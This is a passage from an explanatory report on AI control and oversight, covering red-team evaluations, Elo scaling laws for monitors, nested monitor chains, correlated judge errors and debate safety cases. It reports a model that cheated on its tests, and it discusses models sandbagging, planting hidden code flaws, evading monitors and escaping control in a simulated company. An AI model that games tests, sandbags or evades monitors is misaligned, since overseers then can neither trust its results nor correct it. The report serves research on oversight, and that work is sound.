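A larger difficulty arises if the model is better at attacking than the people who play its part. Pistillo and Stix ask for evidence that the red team is at least as good as the model, which requires an upper limit on the model's ability. But Kovařík and colleagues observe that tests of a model that may sandbag can establish only lower limits. If the company's model made attacks for the red team and they worked better than the engineers' own, the company would know that its engineers weren't good enough. If the model's attacks worked worse, the company couldn't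 tell whether the model was less able or hadn't tried.

The company can give its red team more time, full knowledge of the protocol, and other AI models to help with the search. These advantages may make up for a difference in ability between the team and the model, especially a small one. Without knowing what the model could do, it is hard to establish how large a difference they can offset.

### Three estimates for one model

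Measuring a model's ability can be difficult even when nobody suspects it of underperforming. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

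METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
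|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for tasks the model didn't solve, and the resulting figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement.

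The choice of rule could change whether a company concludes that its red team can match the model. The usual rule is suited to measuring how much legitimate work a model can do. But an assessment of how dangerous a hostile model would be can't simply ignore successful rule-breaking, since a hostile model wouldn't follow the rules.

METR used other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

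METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for people to catch, because this suggested that they would also catch worse misbehaviour. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't determine whether they have, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

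## How measured oversight changes as the overseen model grows stronger

A safety score describes one overseen model and one monitor, and companies replace their models often. Suppose the imaginary company's monitor stops 75% of attempts to plant a flaw when the red team is about as able as this year's model. The company wants to estimate whether the monitor will stop 70% or 20% once a stronger model takes over.

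How measured oversight changes as the overseen model grows stronger depends on whether the monitor improves too. If a company keeps its old monitor, only the overseen model improves. If it upgrades both, the capability gap stays constant when they improve by the same amount and grows when the overseen model improves more. A monitor that would do badly without an upgrade might do better than before if it improved as much as the overseen model. The common claim that stronger models are harder to oversee doesn't distinguish between these cases.

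### Ratings for overseeing and for resisting oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to measure all three cases. "Scalable oversight" means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They had pairs of language models play games against each other, one as the monitor and the other as the model it oversees, and recorded how often each monitor won. They converted the win rates into *Elo ratings*, which chess organisations use to rank players.

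In an Elo system, the difference between two ratings determines each side's chance of winning. If *M* is the monitor's rating at overseeing and *R* is the other model's rating at resisting oversight, then

monitor's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*R* − *M*) ÷ 400

When the ratings are equal, the monitor wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

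Every model gets two ratings in each game, because a model that is good at catching liars may be a poor liar itself. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that brought the formula closest to the win rates they had observed. Adding 100 points to every rating in a game would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only relative to a reference point, and ratings from different games can be compared only if they share one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses similar ratings to compare AI systems that act alone, gives random behaviour a rating of zero.

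The next step was to relate these ratings to general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They assumed that skill at a game follows a line with a flat section at each end:

- Below some level of general ability, skill stays at a floor.
- Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of rating points in the game. This number is the slope.
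- Beyond a higher level, skill stays at a ceiling.

A simple game that models also played shows why the curve is flat at both ends. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model that can't work out a legal move loses, however confused it is. At the other extreme, the first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn, so a model that knows this strategy gains nothing from being more capable.

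Because the data may not cover all three parts of the line (the floor, the slope and the ceiling), Engels and colleagues compared a plain straight line with versions that had a floor, a ceiling or both for each set of ratings. They chose among these using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter.

### A worked example

Suppose the company's monitor and its strong model start evenly matched in the contest over hidden flaws, so the monitor wins 50% of the time. Each then gains 400 points of general ability. The monitor's slope is 0.5 and the strong model's is 1, so the monitor gains 200 points of skill at overseeing while the model gains 400 points of skill at resisting. The monitor is now 200 points behind, and its chance of winning has fallen to 24%, although the gap in general ability hasn't changed.

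The table compares this with the other two cases and with a game in which the slopes are the other way round. All the numbers are invented.

| Change in general ability | Monitor's slope 0.5, model's slope 1 | Monitor's slope 1, model's slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stays the same, model gains 400 | 9% | 24% |
| Both gain 400 | 24% | 76% |
| Monitor gains 200, model gains 400 | 15% | 50% |

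In the right-hand column, a monitor that improves half as fast as the model still wins as often as before. The general rule is that the monitor's chances don't fall as long as

monitor's slope × monitor's gain ≥ model's slope × model's gain

If the monitor in the left-hand column reached its skill ceiling after the first 200 of its 400 points of improvement, it would gain only 100 points of skill, and its chance of winning would be 15% instead of 24%. The company would have paid for the other 200 points without getting any benefit from them.

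### Mafia, debate, code review and a simulated company

Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one mafia member among them. Each day, the surviving players discuss their suspicions in three rounds and then vote someone out. Each night, the mafia member eliminates a villager. The villagers, who act as the monitor, win if they vote out the mafia member. The mafia member wins once only one villager is left.

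In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge decides which answer is correct. The debaters are the overseen side and the judge is the monitor. The questions come from four public data sets, with 20 from each. When a question is about a text, the judge can't read the text and must rely on what the debaters say about it.

The code-review game resembles the imaginary company's problem, and its design draws on Greenblatt and colleagues' original control evaluation. The overseen model tries to put a hidden flaw into one of 225 programs. The monitor judges each altered program five times and takes the majority verdict. If the overseen model fails to produce a working flaw, it loses automatically.

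The last game is set at OpenMind, a fictional AI company. Over several turns, an AI system tries to escape control while the monitor tries to stop it, and a narrator summarises what happens.

| Game | Side that gained more skill from general ability |
|---|---|
| Mafia | Monitor |
| Debate | Monitor |
| Code review | Overseen model |
| Simulated company | Monitor |

In three of the four games, the fitted lines predict better oversight if the overseer and the overseen model gain the same amount of general ability and neither has reached a ceiling. This suggests that oversight doesn't always get harder as models improve.

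Debate stands out most because stronger judges got higher ratings but stronger debaters did not. The same judge would therefore have done about as well after the debaters improved. One likely reason is that a stronger model argues more persuasively for both right and wrong answers.

Code review, the game closest to an ordinary control evaluation, is the exception. At low levels of general ability the monitor had the higher rating, but the overseen model's rating rose faster and eventually overtook it. A company that tested only weak models could therefore wrongly conclude that its monitor would keep the advantage as both models grew stronger. For example, if the monitor starts 100 points ahead and the slopes are those in the left-hand column above, it wins 64% of the time at first, 50% after both models gain 200 points of general ability, and 36% after they gain 400.

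The overseen model's slope was steeper because stronger models botched fewer attempts to produce a working flaw. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the monitor than those of weaker models. A tester who left botched attempts out of the safety score, as some do, would therefore find that stronger models had no advantage in evading review.

This also makes it risky to extrapolate the trend. A model that already produces a working flaw almost every time can't gain much by becoming more reliable, so its rating should level off unless it also learns to make flaws that are harder to notice. The experiment found no sign that models available in early 2025 had learned this, but that is weak evidence about much stronger models.

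### What a score near 50% means in debate

A judge in a two-sided debate can be right half the time by guessing. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and 50% means that the judge got no useful information from the debate. But in code review, a 50% win rate could mean that the monitor stops half of a determined adversary's attempts.

This affects the paper's best-known figures, which are estimates of how often oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 general points when the overseer may use a chain of monitors. Debate has the highest rate, at 51.7%, but that is only 1.7 percentage points better than a coin toss. The other games range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

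The Elo formula can predict results below 50%, the accuracy a judge would get by guessing. If a judge fell 200 points behind, the formula would predict an accuracy of 24%, which would require the debaters to mislead the judge consistently. That is possible, but a judge that was merely confused would stay near 50% however large the gap became.

Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other three games, but this seems too strong for Mafia. If the players always vote out somebody at random, the villagers win 37.5% of the time when the game starts with a vote (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4) and about 47% when it starts with an elimination at night (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3). Villagers who won 30% of their games would therefore be doing worse than chance, even though 30% looks good next to the results for code review.

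People judging debates also score closer to guessing than the headline results suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in front of people with no expertise in them. The debates raised the judges' accuracy in choosing between two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only 7.6 percentage points above chance. Accuracy started below 50% because the study was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

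### How far the fitted lines can be trusted

The experiment on the four games used up to 14 models, whose Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. The weakest and strongest models are 274 points apart, so any prediction for a gap of 400 extends the lines beyond the data. The predictions also assume that neither side reaches a ceiling before the gap gets that large.

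Even a small error in a slope can cause a large error in the prediction at that distance. Suppose the company estimates its model's slope as 1 in the example where both sides gain 400 points, but the true slope could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. The monitor's chance of winning could then be anywhere from 39% (at a slope of 0.7) to 14% (at 1.3). In practice, both sides' slopes are uncertain, so the real range would be wider.

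Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries. They would have preferred to train them to do so, but many of the models belonged to companies that didn't allow it. Training might have steepened the slope for the model evading oversight, the monitor, or both, so it isn't clear which side benefited from using prompts alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in the simulated company so often that the researchers left it out of that game. Another model might have sandbagged and received a low rating for its ability to resist oversight.

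Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers people like, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model deceives or detects deception. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 games in which players interact, and the ratings depended heavily on the type of game. Each of the six best models had a higher rating in games with hidden roles than in games where everyone could see everything, while each of the four smallest had a lower one. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, was rated 857 in the hidden-role games and 959 in the games where everything was visible, yet it came second in the bargaining and trading games. A company that used one overall rating could therefore misjudge the size of the gap between two models and, for some tasks, which one was ahead.

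The hidden-role ratings combine skill at deceiving with skill at detecting, so they can't be used to tell whether oversight gets easier. Separate ratings for the two roles avoid this problem.

The win rates also come without a usefulness score, so they don't show how much honest work a monitor would block.

### When only the overseen model improves

More recent studies test parts of this picture with different tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating what happens when only the overseen model changes. In that study, 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each checked the others' solutions without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. On the Elo scale, this drop is equivalent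 to the checker falling about 400 points further behind the model it checks.

The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model wasn't simply failing on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves in ways a checker can easily see, while strong models tend to make one early error, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it.

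Checkers also accepted slightly more correct solutions when the solver was stronger, so detection and false alarms fell together, as they do when a monitor's threshold becomes more lenient. As in Xu's experiment, the checkers gave only verdicts, not suspicion scores, so the drop from 68% to 17% may overstate how much worse they became at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

These mistakes were unintentional, and such mistakes become rarer as models improve. With invented error rates of 40% for the weak solver and 10% for the strong one, the checker would let through about 13 wrong solutions in every 100 from the weak solver and 8 from the strong one. A company could therefore be better off with the stronger model despite the lower detection rate. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a saboteur, which chooses how often to do harm.

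Two other results are relevant to a monitor that stays the same while the model it oversees grows stronger. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia members from transcripts of Mafia games. It was less accurate when the players were AI models than when they were people. This suggests the models blended in better, although AI players may also sound more alike than people do. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, in which strong models trained by weaker ones appeared to behave as their supervisors wanted while misbehaving in areas the supervisors couldn't judge. This effect grew with the capability gap between the two models.

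The trend is less clear for monitors that read a model's written reasoning instead of its finished work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how informative models' reasoning was and how well they performed. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, better performance went with less informative reasoning in mathematics but more informative reasoning in programming.

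### When the monitor improves too

Zhou and colleagues also measured how checking accuracy changes as checkers get better at solving problems themselves. Averaged over all problems, accuracy rose almost in a straight line. On hard problems, it soon levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and barely rose in the other subjects. On easy problems, it rose steadily at first, then much faster once the checker could solve about 90% of problems itself. A single slope would hide these differences and overstate how much a better checker would help a company whose strong model does the hardest work.

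A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to how well it monitors, as Xu's experiment with nine models suggested. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reports a similar result from a four-player version of Mafia. One villager dies at once, and the other must decide whether to believe the mafia member or a detective who knows the truth. Over 14,000 games with ten models, larger models had no uniform advantage. As the villager, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

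This can be true alongside the earlier finding that villagers gain more than mafia members from general ability, even though the two seem to conflict. A trend can rise across many models while individual models fall far above or below it. Those exceptions may matter more than the trend to a company choosing one monitor.

Costa and Vicente also use a different formula. If *p* is the mafia member's chance of winning, then

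log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where *m* measures how well the mafia member deceives, *d* how well the detective conveys the truth, and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference. In the Elo formula, raising the monitor's rating always helps the monitor. Here, a more responsive villager helps only if the detective is more convincing than the mafia member. If *m* − *d* is 1, raising *v* from 1 to 2 increases the mafia member's chance from 73% to 88%. If *m* − *d* is −1, the same change lowers it from 27% to 12%.

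The formula predicted the results of held-out combinations of models well, but it was least accurate where the mafia member usually won. The researchers also tested only 140 of the 1,000 possible combinations. The formula still suggests that upgrading a monitor could backfire, because a monitor that pays closer attention to explanations may do worse if the untrusted model gives the most persuasive ones.

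*WOLF* (2025) summarises other studies of deception games, which found that models such as GPT-4 lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. These results show which side is ahead now, but not the slope, which describes how quickly each side improves. Monitors could start far behind and still gain more from each improvement.

### Debates with a wide gap

How much help a monitor gets can matter more than the size of the gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems and a weaker one judged the solutions. In one version, the judge received only the strong model's defence of its own answer. In the other, it also received an assessment of the answer from a second copy of the strong model. The last column of the table shows how much the second version improved the judge's macro-F1, which averages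 its scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
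| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps in problem-solving and in the pair with the narrowest, but not in the two in between, so the size of the gap doesn't explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked less after hearing a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

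The researchers caution that five pairs can't establish a general law. The critics were also free to give their actual assessments. A control evaluation would have to treat the critic as another untrusted model and let the red team write the critic's comments, so the judge's trust in the critic might become a weakness.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they replaced the human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The human judges were furthest behind the debaters and gained the most. But they also had the most room to improve, since the AI judges already knew most of the answers. The researchers used public benchmarks to estimate the gaps between judges and debaters, and acknowledge that this is a limited measure.

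### What to expect from a wider gap

If the imaginary company keeps its old monitor, the monitor will probably miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, and it won't improve to offset any gain in the model's skill at evading it. The effect is harder to predict if the company upgrades both models and the gap still grows. Whether oversight then gets better or worse depends on the two slopes, and the published slopes come from other tasks and older models. No result so far supports a rule that oversight is safe up to some number of Elo points and fails beyond it.

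The company could estimate how much its own results change with each generation of attacker and monitor by keeping the tasks and protocol the same, testing several generations of trusted monitors, and giving the red team help from several generations of strong models. If the monitor's results fell by 10 percentage points with each new generation of attacker and rose by 4 with each new monitor, the company would know that upgrading both together was not enough to keep the results from falling. It should still repeat the full evaluation for each new model, because monitors might stop improving at a level none has reached yet, and a trend fitted to past generations would not show this.

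Evaluators also shouldn't assume that stronger models will be less inclined to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested recent models in a game that rewards deception and found that, within the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable models were no less deceptive than the less capable ones. This result doesn't show how often the deception would get past a monitor.

The company's engineers serve as a monitor, but they hardly improve between one model and the next. Better tools may help them, but more information doesn't guarantee better judgement. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers recommend comparing any oversight method with always agreeing with the model. As an honest model improves, agreeing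 with it becomes more accurate, so a reviewer who approves everything can appear to be improving, even though the same reviewer would catch nothing if a model sabotaged its work.

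## Whether a chain of monitors can close the gap

A company could close the gap between a weak monitor and a much stronger model in stages. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger one passes, it becomes the trusted monitor for the next. The imaginary company might use its trusted model to check a mid-sized model, then use the mid-sized model to check the strong one that writes its code. The gap at each step is smaller, but the company now depends on two checks instead of one.

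### The chance that every step succeeds

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* extends its Elo ratings from single contests to chains. A chain succeeds only if the monitor wins at every step, so for *n* steps

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The monitor's chance at step *k* comes from the Elo formula, with *M*ₖ as the monitor's rating at overseeing and *R*ₖ as the overseen model's rating at resisting. The steps divide the gap in general ability equally, so four numbers determine all the ratings:

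- *G*, the general gap, is the difference in general ability between the first monitor and the final model.
- *D*, the domain gap, is the final model's rating at resisting minus the first monitor's rating at overseeing.
- *s* and *t* are the slopes of the fitted lines for the monitors and the overseen models.

If the first monitor's rating is set to 0, then

*M*ₖ = *s* × *G* × (*k* − 1) ÷ *n*

*R*ₖ = *D* − *t* × *G* × (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*

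Suppose that both slopes are 1, the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. The first monitor is then exactly as good at overseeing as the final model is at resisting, even though the final model has 400 more points of general ability. This is a generous assumption, because it means the monitor would be 400 points ahead of a model of equal general ability.

| Steps | Monitor's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
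|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Going from one step to two gives the monitor a lead of 200 points, which more than makes up for having to win twice. A third step adds only 67 points. To match the two-step chain, the monitor would have to win each of the three contests 83.3% of the time, but it wins only 82.3%. The lead can never exceed 400 points, where the monitor wins 91% of contests, so further steps add little to the lead while giving the monitor more chances to fail.

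### When many steps help

When both slopes are 1, the monitor's lead at each step is *G* − *D* − *G*/*n*. Whether a chain helps depends mainly on which side would win at equal general ability, where the monitor's lead is *G* − *D*.

If the game favours neither side, *D* equals *G*, and one step is always best. For a gap of 400, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time, two steps 5.8% and three steps 3.2%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best both in this case and when the game strongly favours the overseen model. Their numerical results show the same for the cases in between.

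If the game strongly favours the monitor, the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10) ÷ 400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability. With a general gap of 2,000 and a domain gap of 500, a single step succeeds 5.3% of the time and a chain of 11 steps succeeds 99.4% of the time. But in this example a monitor already leads an equally able model by 1,500 points and beats it 99.98% of the time, and a chain can only extend an existing advantage to stronger models.

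When the slopes differ, the monitor's lead at equal ability changes along the chain. In the numerical results, the boundary between cases where one step is best and cases where many are lies roughly where the average lead is zero. One step is also best if the first monitor is already as good at overseeing as any model can be, because replacing it with a more capable one gains nothing.

The paper finds, counterintuitively, that for a fixed domain gap, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. This is because the final model needs more general ability to reach the same skill at resisting, so the models at the bottom of the chain must be easier to oversee. A company wouldn't get this benefit by building a stronger model, because that model would usually be better at resisting too.

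### Estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues applied the formula to the lines they had fitted for their four games, trying chains of up to 20 steps and keeping the best.

| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Never falls |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Never falls |
| Code review | 10.0% | Two over a middle range, then one |
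| Simulated company | 9.4% | Never falls |

These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody ran a chain in any of the games. The estimates fall further as the final model gets stronger.

Code review goes back to one step because the overseen models eventually overtake the monitors in that game, so each extra step adds a contest that the monitor will probably lose. In debate, a judge could get 50% by guessing in a single contest, so a chain of two judges who both guessed would get both decisions right 25% of the time.

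Even the best of these estimates falls far short of what other industries require. The paper cites an American target for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. For a five-step chain to fail once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 50,000.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

The formula multiplies the chances together, which is correct only if the steps fail independently. Shared errors can help or hurt, depending on how the company combines its monitors.

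Suppose two monitors each succeed 75% of the time. Their error correlation, *r*, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both succeed is 0.75² + *r* × 0.75 × 0.25.

| Error correlation | Chain of two steps, where both monitors must succeed | Two monitors at one step, where either can stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3% | 93.8% |
| 0.4 | 63.8% | 86.3% |
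| 1 | 75% | 75% |

Errors shared across steps make the chain more reliable, because the failures fall on the same occasions, but a backup monitor is less useful when it shares errors with the monitor it backs up, because it tends to miss the same things. A company that put two monitors at each of two steps would expect the chain to succeed 87.9% of the time if all errors were independent, but only 74.4% of the time if errors within each pair had a correlation of 0.4.

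The chain's improvement depends on each monitor still winning 75% of the time, and a monitor could win less often if it shares errors with the model it is checking. If each step's chance fell to 65%, a chain of two independent steps would succeed only 42% of the time. A hostile model might even hide its flaws where it has trouble spotting them itself, expecting a closely related monitor to have the same trouble.

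### How often models share errors

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

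Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. When they used some of the models as judges, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model had scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41%).

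To show how little a large panel may add, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is their average error correlation. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their error correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of these items may simply have been ambiguous. But adjusting for how much the people disagreed explained only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

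Other tasks give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online products, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

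For a chain, it also matters whether the models sharing errors are close in ability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was only 0.07 for pairs of a frontier model and a much weaker open model.

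Small steps give the monitor a better rating relative to the model it checks, but they also pair models that are more likely to share blind spots, a possible disadvantage that the Elo formula leaves out.

But the low correlation doesn't make the weak models good monitors. On average, the frontier judges were right 89% of the time and the weaker ones 66%. Together with the correlations, those figures give a rough estimate that a weak judge would repeat 43% of a frontier judge's errors, while a frontier judge from another company would repeat 48%. The weak judge would also be wrong about a third of the time when the frontier judge was right. None of these studies involved deliberate sabotage, so the correlations could be higher for flaws that a model chose because monitors tend to miss them.

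### Whether passing a check makes a model trustworthy

Nested oversight also assumes that a model can become a monitor once it passes its check. The games don't test this assumption. Catching a hidden flaw stops one attempt but doesn't make the model that produced it more trustworthy, so the company would have good reason not to use that model as a monitor. If the monitor finds nothing, the model may be honest, may have evaded the check, or may be waiting until it monitors something more important.

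In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The first agent must not be scheming, and later agents are trusted on the basis of these assessments. The researchers argue that the chain could fail even if no agent ever schemes, because an assessment could be convincing but wrong.

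In one example, an AI agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file with "scheming test" in its name. The model being tested could then recognise the test's purpose, and a human reviewer might not think to check the file name. Training can make such errors harder to find because it rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are mainly those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake across many experiments. Ten experiments with the same hidden flaw would look like strong evidence, even if the agents reported every result correctly.

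Bowkis and colleagues also point out that if the next agent will help to assess its successor, people must both show that the agent isn't scheming and be able to judge its research well enough to assess the successor reliably. The product formula covers the ability to judge research only through a rating for skill at the game, which may be a poor measure of skill at judging evidence about safety.

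Researchers have run chains successfully when no model was trying to deceive. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a weak "teacher" model labels questions and a stronger "student" learns from the labels. A small separate network reads the teacher's internal activations, estimates which labels are correct, and discards the rest. With a teacher that answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly, a much larger student improved from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same score as when it trained on the correct answers. When each student became the next teacher, the gains grew over successive steps.

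This shows that a weak model can pass on useful information through a chain. But the teacher had no reason to mislead anyone, and a wrong label only made the student slightly less accurate. The network that estimated trust also worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from general knowledge to chess. Its success on honest mistakes is therefore little evidence that it would recognise sabotage.

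### Debate without intermediate monitors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach in which two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer and a model that simulates human judgement decides individual points. Training rewards the winner. This approach doesn't rely on promoting one monitor after another. There is no capability gap between the critic and the system it criticises, although the judge may still be much weaker.

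Their example is a research agent that works in a sealed data centre for 12 hours, sends out a paper, and is then reset. The case for its safety makes four claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to its best play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a stated limit.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

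This approach keeps the agent's answers and actions subject to debate while the agent is in use, whereas a chain treats one passed check as permanent grounds for trust. The safety case also assumes that the agent could coordinate its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible, so it doesn't rely on those errors being independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 500 actions in each run, at most 1% of them can be bad, and sabotaging the research would take 20 bad actions. The agent can take at most five bad actions in a run, so it can't succeed however well it chooses them. The argument fails if the agent can take 5,000 actions in a run, which would allow up to 50 bad ones, or if a single bad action is enough. It therefore applies only where a few bad actions can't cause serious harm and the resets stop the agent from spreading its sabotage over several runs.

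Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong version of this argument. The agent might avoid trying good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. A debater might also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The simulated judge could share people's systematic errors or collude with the debaters.

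Three of the researchers, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, returned to the subject of debate a year later with Bowkis. They still regard debate as a leading candidate for supervising work that people can't easily check, but they warn that existing versions have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

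## From a test score to deployment scale

The debate-based argument worked only if at most 1% of the agent's actions were bad. A developer would have to support such a figure with tests, which cover far fewer cases than deployment does. The true failure rate may therefore be higher than the measured rate, and even a very low rate can produce failures over enough uses.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

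Suppose the imaginary company's red team runs its best attack 300 times and the safeguards never fail. The measured safety score is 100%, but the attack might still work occasionally. If it truly worked 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A higher rate would make a result with no failures even less likely. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a large number of trials *m* without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *m*. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

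The trials have to be independent. If the company ran 30 tasks ten times each, and each task gave the same result every time, it would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the attack the red team ran.

### How a small rate adds up

If each use has the same failure probability *p*, and the uses are independent, then over *n* uses

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ

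The company's model makes 1,000 code changes a week, or 52,000 a year:

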